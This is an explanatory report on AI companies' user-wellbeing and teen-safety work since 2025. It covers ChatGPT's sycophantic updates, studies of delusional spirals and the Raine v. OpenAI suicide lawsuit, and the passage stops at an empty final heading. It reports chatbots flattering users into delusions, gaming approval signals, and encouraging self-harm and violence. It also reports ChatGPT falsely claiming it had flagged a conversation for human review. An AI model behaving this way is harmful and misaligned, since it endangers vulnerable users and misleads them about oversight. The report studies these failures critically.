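# User wellbeing and teen protection as safety work at AI companies since 2025

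## How AI companies organised safety work before the 2025 lawsuits

User wellbeing work at AI companies is the effort to keep chatbots from harming their users, especially those who are in mental distress or under 18. Companies have to decide how a chatbot should answer someone who mentions suicide, what it should do when a user's beliefs lose touch with reality, how much emotional attachment it should invite, and which features a teenager may use. Most of this work dates from 2025. That August, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who had died by suicide in April, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. By the end of November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

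The number of people ChatGPT could harm has grown quickly since its release in late 2022. More than 400 million people used it each week in early 2025, according to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), and 800 million did by that autumn. BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) reports that the company announced that total at the end of July 2026. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026), from late September, puts the weekly figure at 1.2 billion. Even a harm that affects only one weekly user in ten thousand would have reached 40,000 people in early 2025 and would reach 120,000 now.

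### What determines a chatbot's behaviour

A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that learns from a vast body of text to predict what comes next. This first stage of training makes the model fluent but not a helpful assistant. In a second stage, developers train it on examples of good answers and on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, so that it gives more of the kind of answer people rated highly. Developers can also train it on records of which exchanges users liked. People like agreement and praise, so a known side effect of training on their approval is that the model may become sycophantic, flattering or agreeing with users at the expense of truth or the users' own interests.

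Developers also write rules for how their models should behave, as OpenAI does in its published Model Spec. A developer still has to train the model to follow the rules and check that it does. A system prompt, which is a block of instructions placed ahead of the conversation, works more directly. A developer can make the same model warm or businesslike by changing only this prompt.

Other software monitors the conversation separately from the chatbot. A classifier is a model that sorts messages or accounts into categories. Phang and colleagues built one that takes a snippet of conversation and a single question, such as whether the chatbot's last message used a pet name like "honey" or "sweetie", and outputs yes, no or unsure. The same design can pick out messages that suggest self-harm. A router then uses the label to send the conversation to a different model, such as one that handles sensitive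 subjects more carefully.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe how OpenAI chose which version of its model to release in spring 2025. Engineers made many candidates with slightly different training recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. OpenAI then gave different candidates to some users in an A/B test and compared which answers they preferred and how often they came back. Finally, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone did a "vibe check". In April 2025, OpenAI released an update even though that team thought it felt off. None of the stages they describe measured how users were doing after a month of conversations.

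### Three kinds of safety work

"Safety" at an AI company covers work with quite different aims. Alignment research tries to make AI systems, including future systems more capable than today's, pursue what their developers and users intend. It tries to prevent a model from working towards some other goal, perhaps while appearing to cooperate. Catastrophic-risk testing assesses the worst harm a model could enable, such as by giving real help in making a biological weapon or breaking into critical computer networks, and whether the safeguards are strong enough to allow a release. Trust and safety is older than modern AI, and social media companies have long had departments for it. It tries to prevent harm to and by a product's users through rules, detection, review and enforcement, and its typical target is a person who abuses the service, such as a fraudster or someone who trades in images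 of child abuse.

A lonely man might talk to a chatbot for six hours a day and gradually come to believe that he has made a world-changing discovery. He breaks no rule, so a team that looks for abusers has no reason to notice him. Catastrophic-risk testing deals with harm on a far larger scale than one person. And the model is doing roughly what its training rewarded, which was to please him, rather than pursuing a hidden goal of its own.

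Alignment researchers came closest to the problem of chatbots harming their users' wellbeing. One of them described the danger of "sycophant models" in 2021, and Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had a test for sycophancy in 2022. But such a test scores the model's answers, not how months of those answers affect a person, and Phang and colleagues found comparatively little research on that effect. They borrow the term "socioaffective alignment" for the idea that a system should also suit its user's psychological and social life. The corresponding failure is "social reward hacking", in which a model uses flattery or mirroring to win approval in ways that leave the user worse off over time.

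### Replika and the first internal warnings

OpenAI's staff argued about vulnerable users well before ChatGPT existed. In 2020 outside developers could already build on the company's language model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. Luka, an early partner, made Replika, an app in which users create an AI friend. Replika ran on a specially trained variant of GPT-3, OpenAI's model at the time, according to The Decoder's *Replika reveals a fundamental chatbot dilemma by censoring erotic chats*. The app grew quickly during the pandemic. *Too human and not human enough* (Laestadius, 2022), which examines mental health harms from emotional dependence on Replika, reports that it had over 10 million users in 2022.

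The former head of AI at the companion app Replika told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that many users fell in love with their Replikas and that sexual exchanges were common. When Replika began charging for erotic messages, distraught users wrote on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression, anxiety and suicidal tendencies. Steven Adler, who worked on safety and policy research at OpenAI, remembered reading these posts.

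Gretchen Krueger, a policy researcher at OpenAI, was alarmed that people trusted the model at such moments, since nobody had trained it to provide therapy. She tested how it handled questions about eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, and it sometimes responded with disturbing, detailed guidance. Staff debated the issue in memos and on the office messaging system. Krueger and others thought it was risky to let Replika use the technology at all, while others argued that adults should be free to do what they wanted. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI changed its usage policy to ban developers from using its tools for "adult content".

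That rule dealt with sex, which was only part of Krueger's concern. A companion app with no erotic content can still foster dependence, and a general-purpose assistant can still give dangerous advice to someone with an eating disorder. Krueger later said that some of the harm to users was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen", and she attributed the risk to training chatbots to keep people coming back. She was speaking in hindsight as a former insider, but the memos, the parting with Replika and the policy change all point to a real dispute at the time.

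In 2023 Microsoft built OpenAI's technology into its search engine Bing, and in long conversations the chatbot made threats and told a newspaper columnist that it loved him. This led to discussion inside OpenAI of "misaligned models" and how they might manipulate people. In May 2024 the company demonstrated Advanced Voice Mode, a spoken version of ChatGPT that sighs and pauses for breath. Outside testers thanked it more often than they had thanked the text version, and some told it "I'll miss you" when the testing ended. OpenAI's safety researchers decided to study how such a product affected its users' emotional lives, which the company had never done before.

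### The OpenAI and MIT study

OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published the results of a joint project in March 2025. OpenAI studied how people used ChatGPT in everyday life, and the two groups ran a controlled trial together.

For the first half, Phang and colleagues ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for "affective cues" such as expressions of affection, requests for support or signs of loneliness. No human read the conversations. The researchers focused on Advanced Voice Mode and compared a random sample of its users with "power users", people who had been among its 1,000 heaviest users on at least one day. In November 2024 they sent both groups an 11-question survey and received 4,076 responses, 2,333 from the random sample and 1,743 from power users.

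Most conversations had little emotional content. Among roughly 6,000 power users who mostly spoke English, the majority almost never triggered most of the classifiers for emotional cues. In the top tenth, the cues appeared regularly, and for a few people they appeared in more than half of all conversations. In a survey, power users were slightly more likely than other users to call ChatGPT a friend and to be upset by changes in its voice or personality, though only a minority of either group saw it as a friend. The survey covered only people who chose to answer a pop-up, so its percentages are weak evidence about users in general. The concentration of emotional cues among a few users is a more reliable finding because it comes from behaviour, and it means that an average over all users would hide what was happening to those few.

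*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial. The researchers recruited 2,539 adults and paid $100 to each of the 981 who finished. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of nine groups, which combined three forms of the chatbot with three kinds of task. The chatbot used text, a neutral and professional voice, or an engaging and expressive voice. Some participants received a personal topic each day, such as what they were most grateful for, some received an impersonal one, and the rest chose their own topics.

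Standard questionnaires measured four outcomes:

| Outcome | Scale | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness | 1–4 | The feeling of isolation |
| Socialisation | 0–5 | Contact with family and friends |
| Emotional dependence | 1–5 | Distress at separation from the chatbot and a felt need for it |
| Problematic use | 1–5 | Compulsive use with bad effects on the user's life |

The first version of the paper found that at equal usage the voice groups did somewhat better than the text group, but this advantage faded among people who talked for longer. The revised version no longer presents this as its main finding, and in it Fang and colleagues report no significant effect of the assigned conditions. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day ended the month lonelier, saw less of other people, and scored higher on dependence and problematic use.

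This does not prove that heavy use harms people. The researchers randomly assigned the voice and the topic, which lets them infer the effects of those, but participants decided how long to talk. A breakup in the second week, for example, might have made someone both lonelier and more inclined to talk to ChatGPT. Phang and colleagues found that people who socialised less at the outset went on to use the chatbot more, although the correlation was very weak (−0.09). The correlation between usage and the change in socialisation over the month was stronger, at −0.22, but still accounted for only about 5 per cent of the variation between people.

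The link between time spent using the chatbot and loneliness held after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting scores, so it cannot be explained simply by lonely people using the chatbot more and staying lonely. That adjustment does not account for events during the month, however. The randomised part of the trial offers weak evidence that time alone may not do harm. Participants with the engaging voice talked for an average of 6.2 minutes a day, against 4.4 for those with text, but did not have worse outcomes. The difference of under two minutes is too small to settle much. The joint summary, OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), describes the links with personal traits and long daily use as "not causal". Cathy Mengying Fang of MIT was also wary of readers concluding that more use necessarily does harm, according to MIT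 Media Lab's *OpenAI Study Finds Links Between ChatGPT Use and Loneliness*.

The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the holidays could explain why participants as a whole became slightly less lonely and also socialised less. More than 60 per cent of recruits did not finish. The heaviest user averaged under 28 minutes a day, whereas the people in crisis whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries later wrote about spent many hours a day with ChatGPT. Both halves of the project excluded anyone who reported being under 18. The best evidence OpenAI had in the spring of 2025 therefore concerned adults, mostly light users, over four weeks. It gave good reason to look closely at the heaviest users but almost no information about teenagers.

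### What OpenAI monitored in early 2025

OpenAI had an investigations team that searched for misuse of ChatGPT. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and, as the law requires, child exploitation material. OpenAI was not yet searching conversations for signs of self-harm or psychological distress, and it did not see how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

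Lack of technology is a poor explanation for the absence of a safeguard for individual users in danger. The classifiers in the affective-use study already included one for vulnerability and one for possible dependence on the chatbot, and OpenAI had run them over millions of conversations. Turning them into a safeguard would still have taken a good deal of work. Phang and colleagues had checked each classifier against only a small set of examples and trusted them to describe patterns across many conversations, not to judge a single one. To protect privacy, their process also kept the labels, discarded the text and let no one read the conversations. A system to help a particular user in danger would have needed far more reliable labels and a decision about who, if anyone, should see them.

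## The GPT-4o updates of 2025 and the reports of delusional crises

In March 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received many puzzling emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the behaviour "got on our radar" through these emails. ChatGPT's default model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in May 2024 and updated several times since. In April 2025 another update made the problem public.

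### The version called HH

HH was the staff's name for the candidate that did best in the A/B test for the April update. Four employees said users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Model Behavior, the team behind the "vibe check", thought HH did too much to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem of sycophancy. OpenAI released HH anyway, completing the rollout on Friday 25 April.

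OpenAI's own post-mortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), differs in saying that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing. It acknowledges that some expert testers found the model slightly off, but says that some were more worried about tone and style. The disagreement may be partly about wording, since gushing praise is also a matter of tone. In both accounts, OpenAI had good metrics but negative feedback from testers, and relied on the metrics.

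Users objected within hours. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. OpenAI changed the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery and began a full rollback on Monday that took about a day.

The tests that could block a release dealt mainly with malicious users. OpenAI also checked answers to questions about suicide and health, but it had no release test for sycophancy. Its researchers were studying emotional reliance and "mirroring", in which a model reflects the user's views and mood, but that work was not yet part of the release process. After the rollback, the company promised to treat a model's personality as a possible reason to block a launch, even when A/B results looked good.

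### Why training on approval produces flattery

In reinforcement learning, OpenAI trains a model to give answers that score higher, and each score combines several reward signals. Some signals measure whether an answer is correct or follows OpenAI's rules. The April update added one based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

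An example with invented numbers shows how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer to a bad business plan scores 0.9 on quality and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality counts for 80 per cent of the total, the frank answer scores higher, 0.82 to 0.66. If approval counts for 60 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.78 to 0.66. Training repeats this comparison many times, and the model learns to give whichever kind of answer reliably scores higher, even if nobody intended it to flatter users.

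The timing of feedback makes the problem worse, because people press a thumbs-up button seconds after reading an answer, while the harm from a bad plan appears months later and they may never trace it back to the chatbot. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. A user who is losing touch with reality is a particularly poor judge of an answer about his own beliefs, because the answer that confirms them will seem the most perceptive.

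### What the rollback left in place

OpenAI went back to GG, a version released in late March. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company did not go back further because it did not want to lose GG's gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI described GG as more balanced, which it was compared with HH, but Altman had conceded that more than one recent update was "too sycophant-y and annoying", and GG was among them.

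The rollback therefore reversed only the last step of a longer drift toward flattery. HH was so flattering that ordinary users complained and mocked it. A less flattering model draws fewer complaints, and a susceptible person can talk to it for weeks without finding it absurd. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found that ChatGPT still acted as a "yes-man echo chamber" for some people through the spring and summer.

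### Nearly 50 crises

By November 2025 the New York Times had identified almost 50 people who went through a mental health crisis while talking to ChatGPT. Hospitals admitted nine of them, and three died. The count includes all kinds of mental health crises, but delusions appear repeatedly in the published stories. ChatGPT assured a young mother in Maine that she could reach spirits from another dimension, and it told a New York accountant that he was living in a simulated reality. *An Echo Chamber of One* (2026), an article on whether "AI psychosis" should be a diagnosis, lists three common themes: a spiritual awakening or hidden truth, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes is mutual. Some of the people affected have since sued. Ars Technica's *Man told ChatGPT he was feeling delusional. ChatGPT insisted he was Jesus* (2026) describes the complaint filed by one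 of them, Michael Lines.

Press cases can establish that such conversations happen, how bad they get and what they have in common, but not how frequent they are. Reporters hear from people who recover enough to write to them, or from bereaved families, so three deaths in 50 cases cannot show how often a crisis is fatal. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 per cent of weekly users, about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, but this estimate counts signs in conversations rather than crises.

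The number alone also can't show that ChatGPT did any harm. More than a million people worldwide develop schizophrenia or a related disorder each year, according to Columbia Magazine. ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users in autumn 2025, about a tenth of the world's population. At the average risk, about 100,000 of them would develop such a disorder in a year even if ChatGPT had no effect, and many would be using it at the time. Determining whether it contributed requires reading the conversations.

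### Allan Brooks's three weeks

The best documented conversation is that of Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old corporate recruiter in Toronto with no history of mental illness. In May 2025, after OpenAI had withdrawn HH, he asked ChatGPT an innocuous question about mathematics. Over the next three weeks he spent 300 hours in the conversation, writing about 90,000 words and receiving more than a million. ChatGPT persuaded him that he had discovered a formula that could bring down the internet and advised him to warn national security agencies.

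Brooks repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether his discovery was real, and it assured him more than fifty times that it was, according to a review of such cases by Jutla, Onwuzulike and colleagues. Repeating a question is a sensible way to test a claim if the answers are independent, but each of these answers depended on the whole conversation so far, which by then consisted largely of ChatGPT's own enthusiastic replies. Brooks stopped believing in the discovery with the help of Google's Gemini, a chatbot that had played no part in developing the theory.

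Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, obtained the full transcript of Brooks's conversation with ChatGPT and analysed it with some of the classifiers that OpenAI and MIT had built for their study of emotional use. In a sample of 200 messages, more than 85 per cent of ChatGPT's replies showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks and more than 90 per cent affirmed his uniqueness, according to TechCrunch's *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (2025). The classifiers are unreliable on any single message, but a few wrong labels would not explain rates this high. Adler complained that OpenAI already had tools that could detect the behaviour but had not connected them to anything that would act on it.

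Near the end, Brooks realised what had happened and tried to report it. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now for review by OpenAI". It later told him that the session had submitted "multiple critical flags" and the conversation was marked for human review. None of this was true, because ChatGPT had no ability to report conversations to OpenAI. Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*, reports that Adler, who had worked at OpenAI for four years, found the claims so convincing that he asked the company whether ChatGPT had gained this ability. A language model produces text that fits the conversation, and a promise to escalate fits a complaint whether or not a reporting system exists. A user who believes the promise may stop trying to reach a person.

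Brooks contacted OpenAI's support staff several times, sending excerpts from his conversations and describing the harm to him. According to Adler, they sent mostly generic replies, including advice on personalisation settings, and did not pass the case to the trust and safety team. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how ChatGPT responds to people in distress, including by encouraging breaks in long sessions. Adler also recommended nudging users to start new chats, so that ChatGPT's earlier agreement with them would not carry over.

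### Studies of chat logs

One man's transcript might not be typical. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had suffered psychological harm, mostly from conversations with GPT-4o. They defined 28 categories of behaviour and had a language model label every message. On a sample of 560, its labels matched the majority judgment of human annotators 77.9 per cent of the time.

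More than 70 per cent of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic (more than 80 per cent in another passage of the paper). In 37.5 per cent, the chatbot ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas, and in 21.2 per cent it presented itself as sentient. Conversations continued more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest as they did after other messages. In response to the 69 messages in which users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to help in 56.4 per cent of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9 per cent. It responded worse to the 82 messages about violence, discouraging violence in 16.7 per cent of cases and encouraging it in a third, although the figure for encouragement is 17 per cent in one passage of the paper.

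Many of the 19 came from a support group for people harmed by chatbots, and the researchers left out logs that showed no delusions. The percentages therefore describe only conversations that went wrong and don't measure how common such conversations are.

They also leave open who was leading whom. Mehta, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Delusion*, tackled that with nearly the same set of logs. In their model every delusional message gives a push to later messages by both parties, and the push fades with each turn. For a message from the user, the equation is roughly:

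log-odds of delusion = baseline + (push from the chatbot's earlier messages) + (push from the user's own earlier messages)

A matching equation describes the chatbot's messages. To test whether the chatbot only echoed the user, the researchers removed its influence on the user from the model, which then fit the logs much worse.

Users had a strong effect on the chatbot, but that effect halved in about half a turn. The chatbot's effect on users started at less than a quarter of that strength but took 0.8 of a turn to halve, so it was the larger of the two after about two turns. The chatbot's effect on itself lasted longest, with a half-life of 2.5 turns, and on average it roughly tripled the odds that the next reply would be delusional too. These results suggest that the user supplies new delusional ideas and the chatbot keeps them going.

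Mehta and colleagues caution that their results show prediction over time and do not prove cause. If a user is sleeping less each night, his growing mania could shape both what he writes and how the chatbot replies, and part of that effect would appear in the statistical model as the chatbot's influence. An experiment that deliberately fed people delusions would settle whether the chatbot was the cause, but no ethics board would allow it.

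Researchers can experiment on the chatbot instead. In *DelusionEval*, Moore, Mock and colleagues (2026) took 589 excerpts from 18 users' real conversations. At each user message, they had other models write the next reply, and a language model judged the replies.

| Who wrote the replies | Delusional behaviour | Sycophantic behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Original chatbots (mostly GPT-4o) | 86.2% | 62.2% |
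| GPT-4 Turbo | 32.3% | about 21% |
| GPT-4o, run again | 50.3% | 35.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | about 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.1% | 37.6% |

The original chatbots score worst partly because the researchers chose these stretches for their bad replies, which is also why GPT-4o does better on a second run. Comparisons between the other rows are fairer. GPT-4o did worse than its predecessor, GPT-4 Turbo, so the problem did not simply shrink as models became more capable. GPT-5.4, which OpenAI has since superseded, did much better, though about one in six of its replies still counted as delusional.

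When Moore, Mock and colleagues added another 350 earlier messages to the start of a conversation, the rate of failing to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0 to 41.1 per cent. This fits what happened to Brooks, and it means safety tests of one or two messages will miss much of the danger. But all three studies draw largely on the same few people, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among three separate samples would be.

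Simulated users avoid that limit. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025) tested eight models on 16 scripted scenarios, each with 12 turns in which the user's delusion gradually hardened. In one scenario, a model refused the name and role of soulmate that the user offered it, recognised talk of "joining me in my world" as a possible sign of suicide, and gave emergency contacts. In another, the user disguised the founding of a cult as plans for a commune, and every model did badly. Scripts can test a situation before a real person experiences it, but scripted users do not change their minds, so the tests measure only the chatbot's side of the interaction. *AI Psychosis* (2026) found that the escalation weakened substantially when the chatbot's replies took account of a running score of how delusional the user's language had become, which suggests a possible remedy.

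### Clinical records

Psychiatric records cover a more typical group of patients. PsyPost reports that researchers in Denmark searched the notes of nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025 for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty common misspellings. They found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have harmed their mental health, and Aarhus University's *New research* lists delusions among the most common harms. Søren Dinesen Østergaard, the Aarhus psychiatrist who had suggested in 2023 that chatbots might feed delusions, called these cases "the tip of the iceberg" in NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns*. He also acknowledged that part of the increase over time probably came from staff becoming more aware of the technology.

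Bergson, Vassall and colleagues searched the records of 215,712 patients at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee for *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (2026). In 28 patients (0.013 per cent), chatbot use had made a psychosis worse. The researchers judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these patients, become the subject of the delusion in six, and set off new symptoms in three who had previously been healthy. They could not classify the remaining patient.

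Seventeen of the 28 patients were having their first psychotic episode, a much higher share than among psychotic patients who used chatbots harmlessly. But 25 had taken psychiatric drugs before, and 16 had been in a psychiatric hospital. Twenty-four of the cases date from after the release of GPT-4o, but so does most of ChatGPT's growth. Both the Danish and the American figures are minimum counts, because they depend on a clinician asking about chatbots and writing down the answer.

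### Cause, aggravation or coincidence

According to Columbia Magazine, researchers at Columbia University see no reason to think that chatbot use alone can cause psychosis. They suspect that the people in the reported cases were already close to serious illness. The Vanderbilt patients mostly fit this view. People developing psychosis are often awake at night, isolated and preoccupied with an idea, and a chatbot is available at any hour to discuss it. Earlier patients had delusions involving radio and television, and few psychiatrists concluded that broadcasts had caused their illness.

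Unlike a television set, however, a chatbot can respond to a person's delusions. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his thirties whose mania began with drugs. The chatbot contradicted his doctors' advice and appeared to confirm his delusions. A chatbot that does this can seriously harm someone without causing their illness, by prolonging an episode or keeping them from treatment. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes a mechanism in which a user's vulnerability interacts with a model's sycophancy and its tendency to make things up.

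Brooks's case challenges the view that only people who are already mentally ill are affected. One could reply that he was never psychotic, since psychiatry's standard manual defines delusions as fixed beliefs that do not change in light of conflicting evidence, and he gave up his belief once Gemini contradicted it. Perhaps he was sane, and a persuasive and apparently expert source misled him for three weeks. If so, his case would be consistent with the claim that chatbots do not cause psychosis, but it would also mean that people with no mental illness are at risk.

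Current evidence best supports the view that chatbots aggravate existing problems. A few patients may have become ill because of a chatbot, but nobody has followed users over time while accounting for their earlier risk. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that the existing evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis. The distinction between causing and aggravating illness matters less to a company deciding what to build than to a psychiatrist. Mental health professionals told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that 5 to 15 per cent of the population may be prone to delusional thinking. If ChatGPT's users are typical, that would have been between 40 and 120 million of them in autumn 2025.

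### GPT-5, Code Orange and the end of GPT-4o

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default with GPT-5, which validated users less, pushed back against delusional thinking and did better in outside tests. Many users hated it and called it cold, and some said they had lost a friend. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers within days. In mid-October Altman said the company had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and could make ChatGPT friendlier again, and customers gained a choice of personalities such as "quirky" or "friendly".

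That same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four people with access to OpenAI's Slack described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that the company faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer version of the chatbot was not connecting with users. A linked memo listed goals, including raising daily active users by 5 per cent before the end of the year.

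The target does not show that OpenAI loosened any safeguard, because a company can also win users with faster answers or better search. OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement" and says people return because ChatGPT is useful. But HH had beaten its rivals in April on measures including daily return. Daily return rises both when a chatbot becomes more useful and when it becomes more flattering, so a team trying to increase it needs another measure to distinguish the two.

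OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, over the protests of users who were attached to it. Removing a model that feeds delusions can also be dangerous. Throughout the logs that Moore, Anthis and colleagues studied, users feared that "their" chatbot would be erased, and this fear fed delusions about the companies that make chatbots. In April 2025 Alex Taylor, a 35-year-old with bipolar and schizoaffective disorders, came to believe that OpenAI had murdered a conscious being inside ChatGPT by removing her. According to Nolan, he told the chatbot that he planned to "spill blood" and to provoke the police into shooting him. That day he reportedly charged at officers with a knife, and they shot and killed him.

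## Raine v. OpenAI and the coordinated California lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their son Adam, a 16-year-old high school student. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) describes the suit as the first of its kind against the company. Adam had used ChatGPT regularly since September 2024 and died on 11 April 2025. His parents blame GPT-4o as it was before the HH update. OpenAI finished releasing that update two weeks after his death, so he is unlikely to have talked to the updated version.

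### What the Raines allege

Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from the *First Amended Complaint*, which the family's lawyers, Edelson PC, filed on 22 October 2025. The lawyers quote Adam's chat logs, so the wording is probably accurate, but they chose the passages, and OpenAI disputes how those passages portray the conversations.

At first Adam asked ChatGPT for help with geometry, chemistry and Spanish, and with the rules for teenage drivers. In late autumn he began to write about loneliness and about feeling nothing after his grandmother and his dog died. The Raines allege that by January 2025 ChatGPT was giving him instructions for suicide. According to Fortune (2025), he attempted suicide in March and uploaded a photograph of his injuries, and ChatGPT allegedly advised him on how to hide them.

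The family also alleges that ChatGPT drew Adam away from other people. When he mentioned his brother, it replied that his brother had met only "the version of you you let him see". Later he wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans so that someone would find it and try to stop him. ChatGPT urged him not to, and suggested making their conversation "the first place where someone actually sees you". This exchange is especially damaging to OpenAI because ChatGPT discouraged a step that might have led someone to save him. Five days before his death, ChatGPT offered to draft a note to his parents. On his last night he sent it a photograph of his preparations, and it replied with further instructions.

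### What OpenAI's classifier flagged

OpenAI has a moderation classifier that estimates the probability that each message contains self-harm, violence or sexual content. The Raines allege that it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week in April 2025. Adam mentioned suicide 213 times, and ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. ChatGPT's memory feature had stored his age, and by March he was using ChatGPT for nearly four hours a day. No software ended a conversation, although ChatGPT routinely refuses to reproduce whole copyrighted books.

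Edelson PC presents the scores as records that OpenAI's systems made while Adam was alive. But OpenAI also offers the classifier to outside developers, so anyone with the chat logs could calculate such scores afterwards. If OpenAI had the scores at the time, it had a warning but had built nothing to act on it, whereas scores the lawyers produced later would show only that OpenAI could have known. Discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant documents, should settle when the scores were made.

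The photograph from the last night scored 0 per cent for self-harm, even though it followed months of conversation about suicide. A safeguard that assessed each item alone would have missed it, but counting flags per week would have given a clear signal by the spring.

### The rules for conversations about suicide

In the October version of their complaint, the Raines allege that OpenAI deliberately loosened its rules on self-harm. Under guidelines from July 2022, the model had to refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts acts of self-harm". On 8 May 2024, five days before it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the first Model Spec. Under the new rules, the assistant was supposed to let users feel heard, encourage them to seek support and offer crisis resources, but not "change or quit the conversation". On 12 February 2025, OpenAI took self-harm off its list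 of disallowed content and moved it to a section on taking "extra care in risky situations". The family says Adam's use then rose from a few dozen chats a day in January to more than 300 a day by April.

The Raines interpret the old rule broadly. It covered requests for harmful content, and a boy who writes that he feels suicidal has not requested any. The 2025 rules still barred the model from encouraging or enabling self-harm. If ChatGPT wrote what the lawyers quote, it broke the rule in force at the time, so the change in wording cannot fully explain its replies. The rise in Adam's use is also weak evidence, because a worsening illness could have caused it too.

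The instruction never to quit a conversation is harder for OpenAI to defend, since ending the exchange was the one safeguard left once the replies had become dangerous. Its purpose was still reasonable, because a flat refusal can leave a suicidal person feeling rejected. Even the clinicians whose September 2025 open letter the family cites wanted ChatGPT to say at once that it is not human and direct the user to a trusted person or a crisis line, rather than just refuse.

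The Raines have better evidence on testing, because it comes from OpenAI. In the system card for GPT-5, a technical report published on 7 August 2025, GPT-4o scored 100 per cent on refusing self-harm instructions when testers sent a single prompt, but 73.5 per cent in conversations of several turns. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI also acknowledged that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The Raines' lawyers infer that OpenAI had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single prompts before release. They also allege, relying on press reports, that Altman brought the launch forward to beat a Google event by a day and compressed months of planned safety testing into a week.

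### The claims and the remedies

The Raines are suing three OpenAI companies, Altman, and employees and investors they have not yet named. Their central claim is strict product liability, which requires them to prove that the product was defective and that the defect was a substantial factor in the injury, but not that its maker was careless. In California, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or if its risks outweigh its benefits. The Raines say GPT-4o is defective by both tests, and that OpenAI also failed to warn families about dependency and about safeguards that weaken over time.

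The parents also base negligence claims on the same complaints about design and warnings, and these claims do require them to prove a lack of reasonable care. Another claim, under California's unfair competition law, relies partly on the state's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide and partly on its licensing rules for psychotherapists. The wrongful-death claim is for the parents' own loss, while a separate survival action covers the claims Adam could have brought if he had lived.

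The family wants damages, including punitive damages, and a refund of Adam's subscription. They also want a court order that would require OpenAI to:

- verify users' ages, and obtain parental consent for minors
- end a conversation automatically when it turns to methods of suicide, and refuse such requests in a way users cannot get around
- notify parents when a minor expresses suicidal thoughts
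- warn users about psychological dependency, and stop marketing ChatGPT to minors without safety disclosures
- submit to an independent audit every quarter

In their complaint, the Raines also ask that OpenAI delete models built from conversations with minors obtained without proper safeguards. That could cost OpenAI far more than damages to one family, since it might have to retrain models that hundreds of millions of people use.

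### OpenAI's answer

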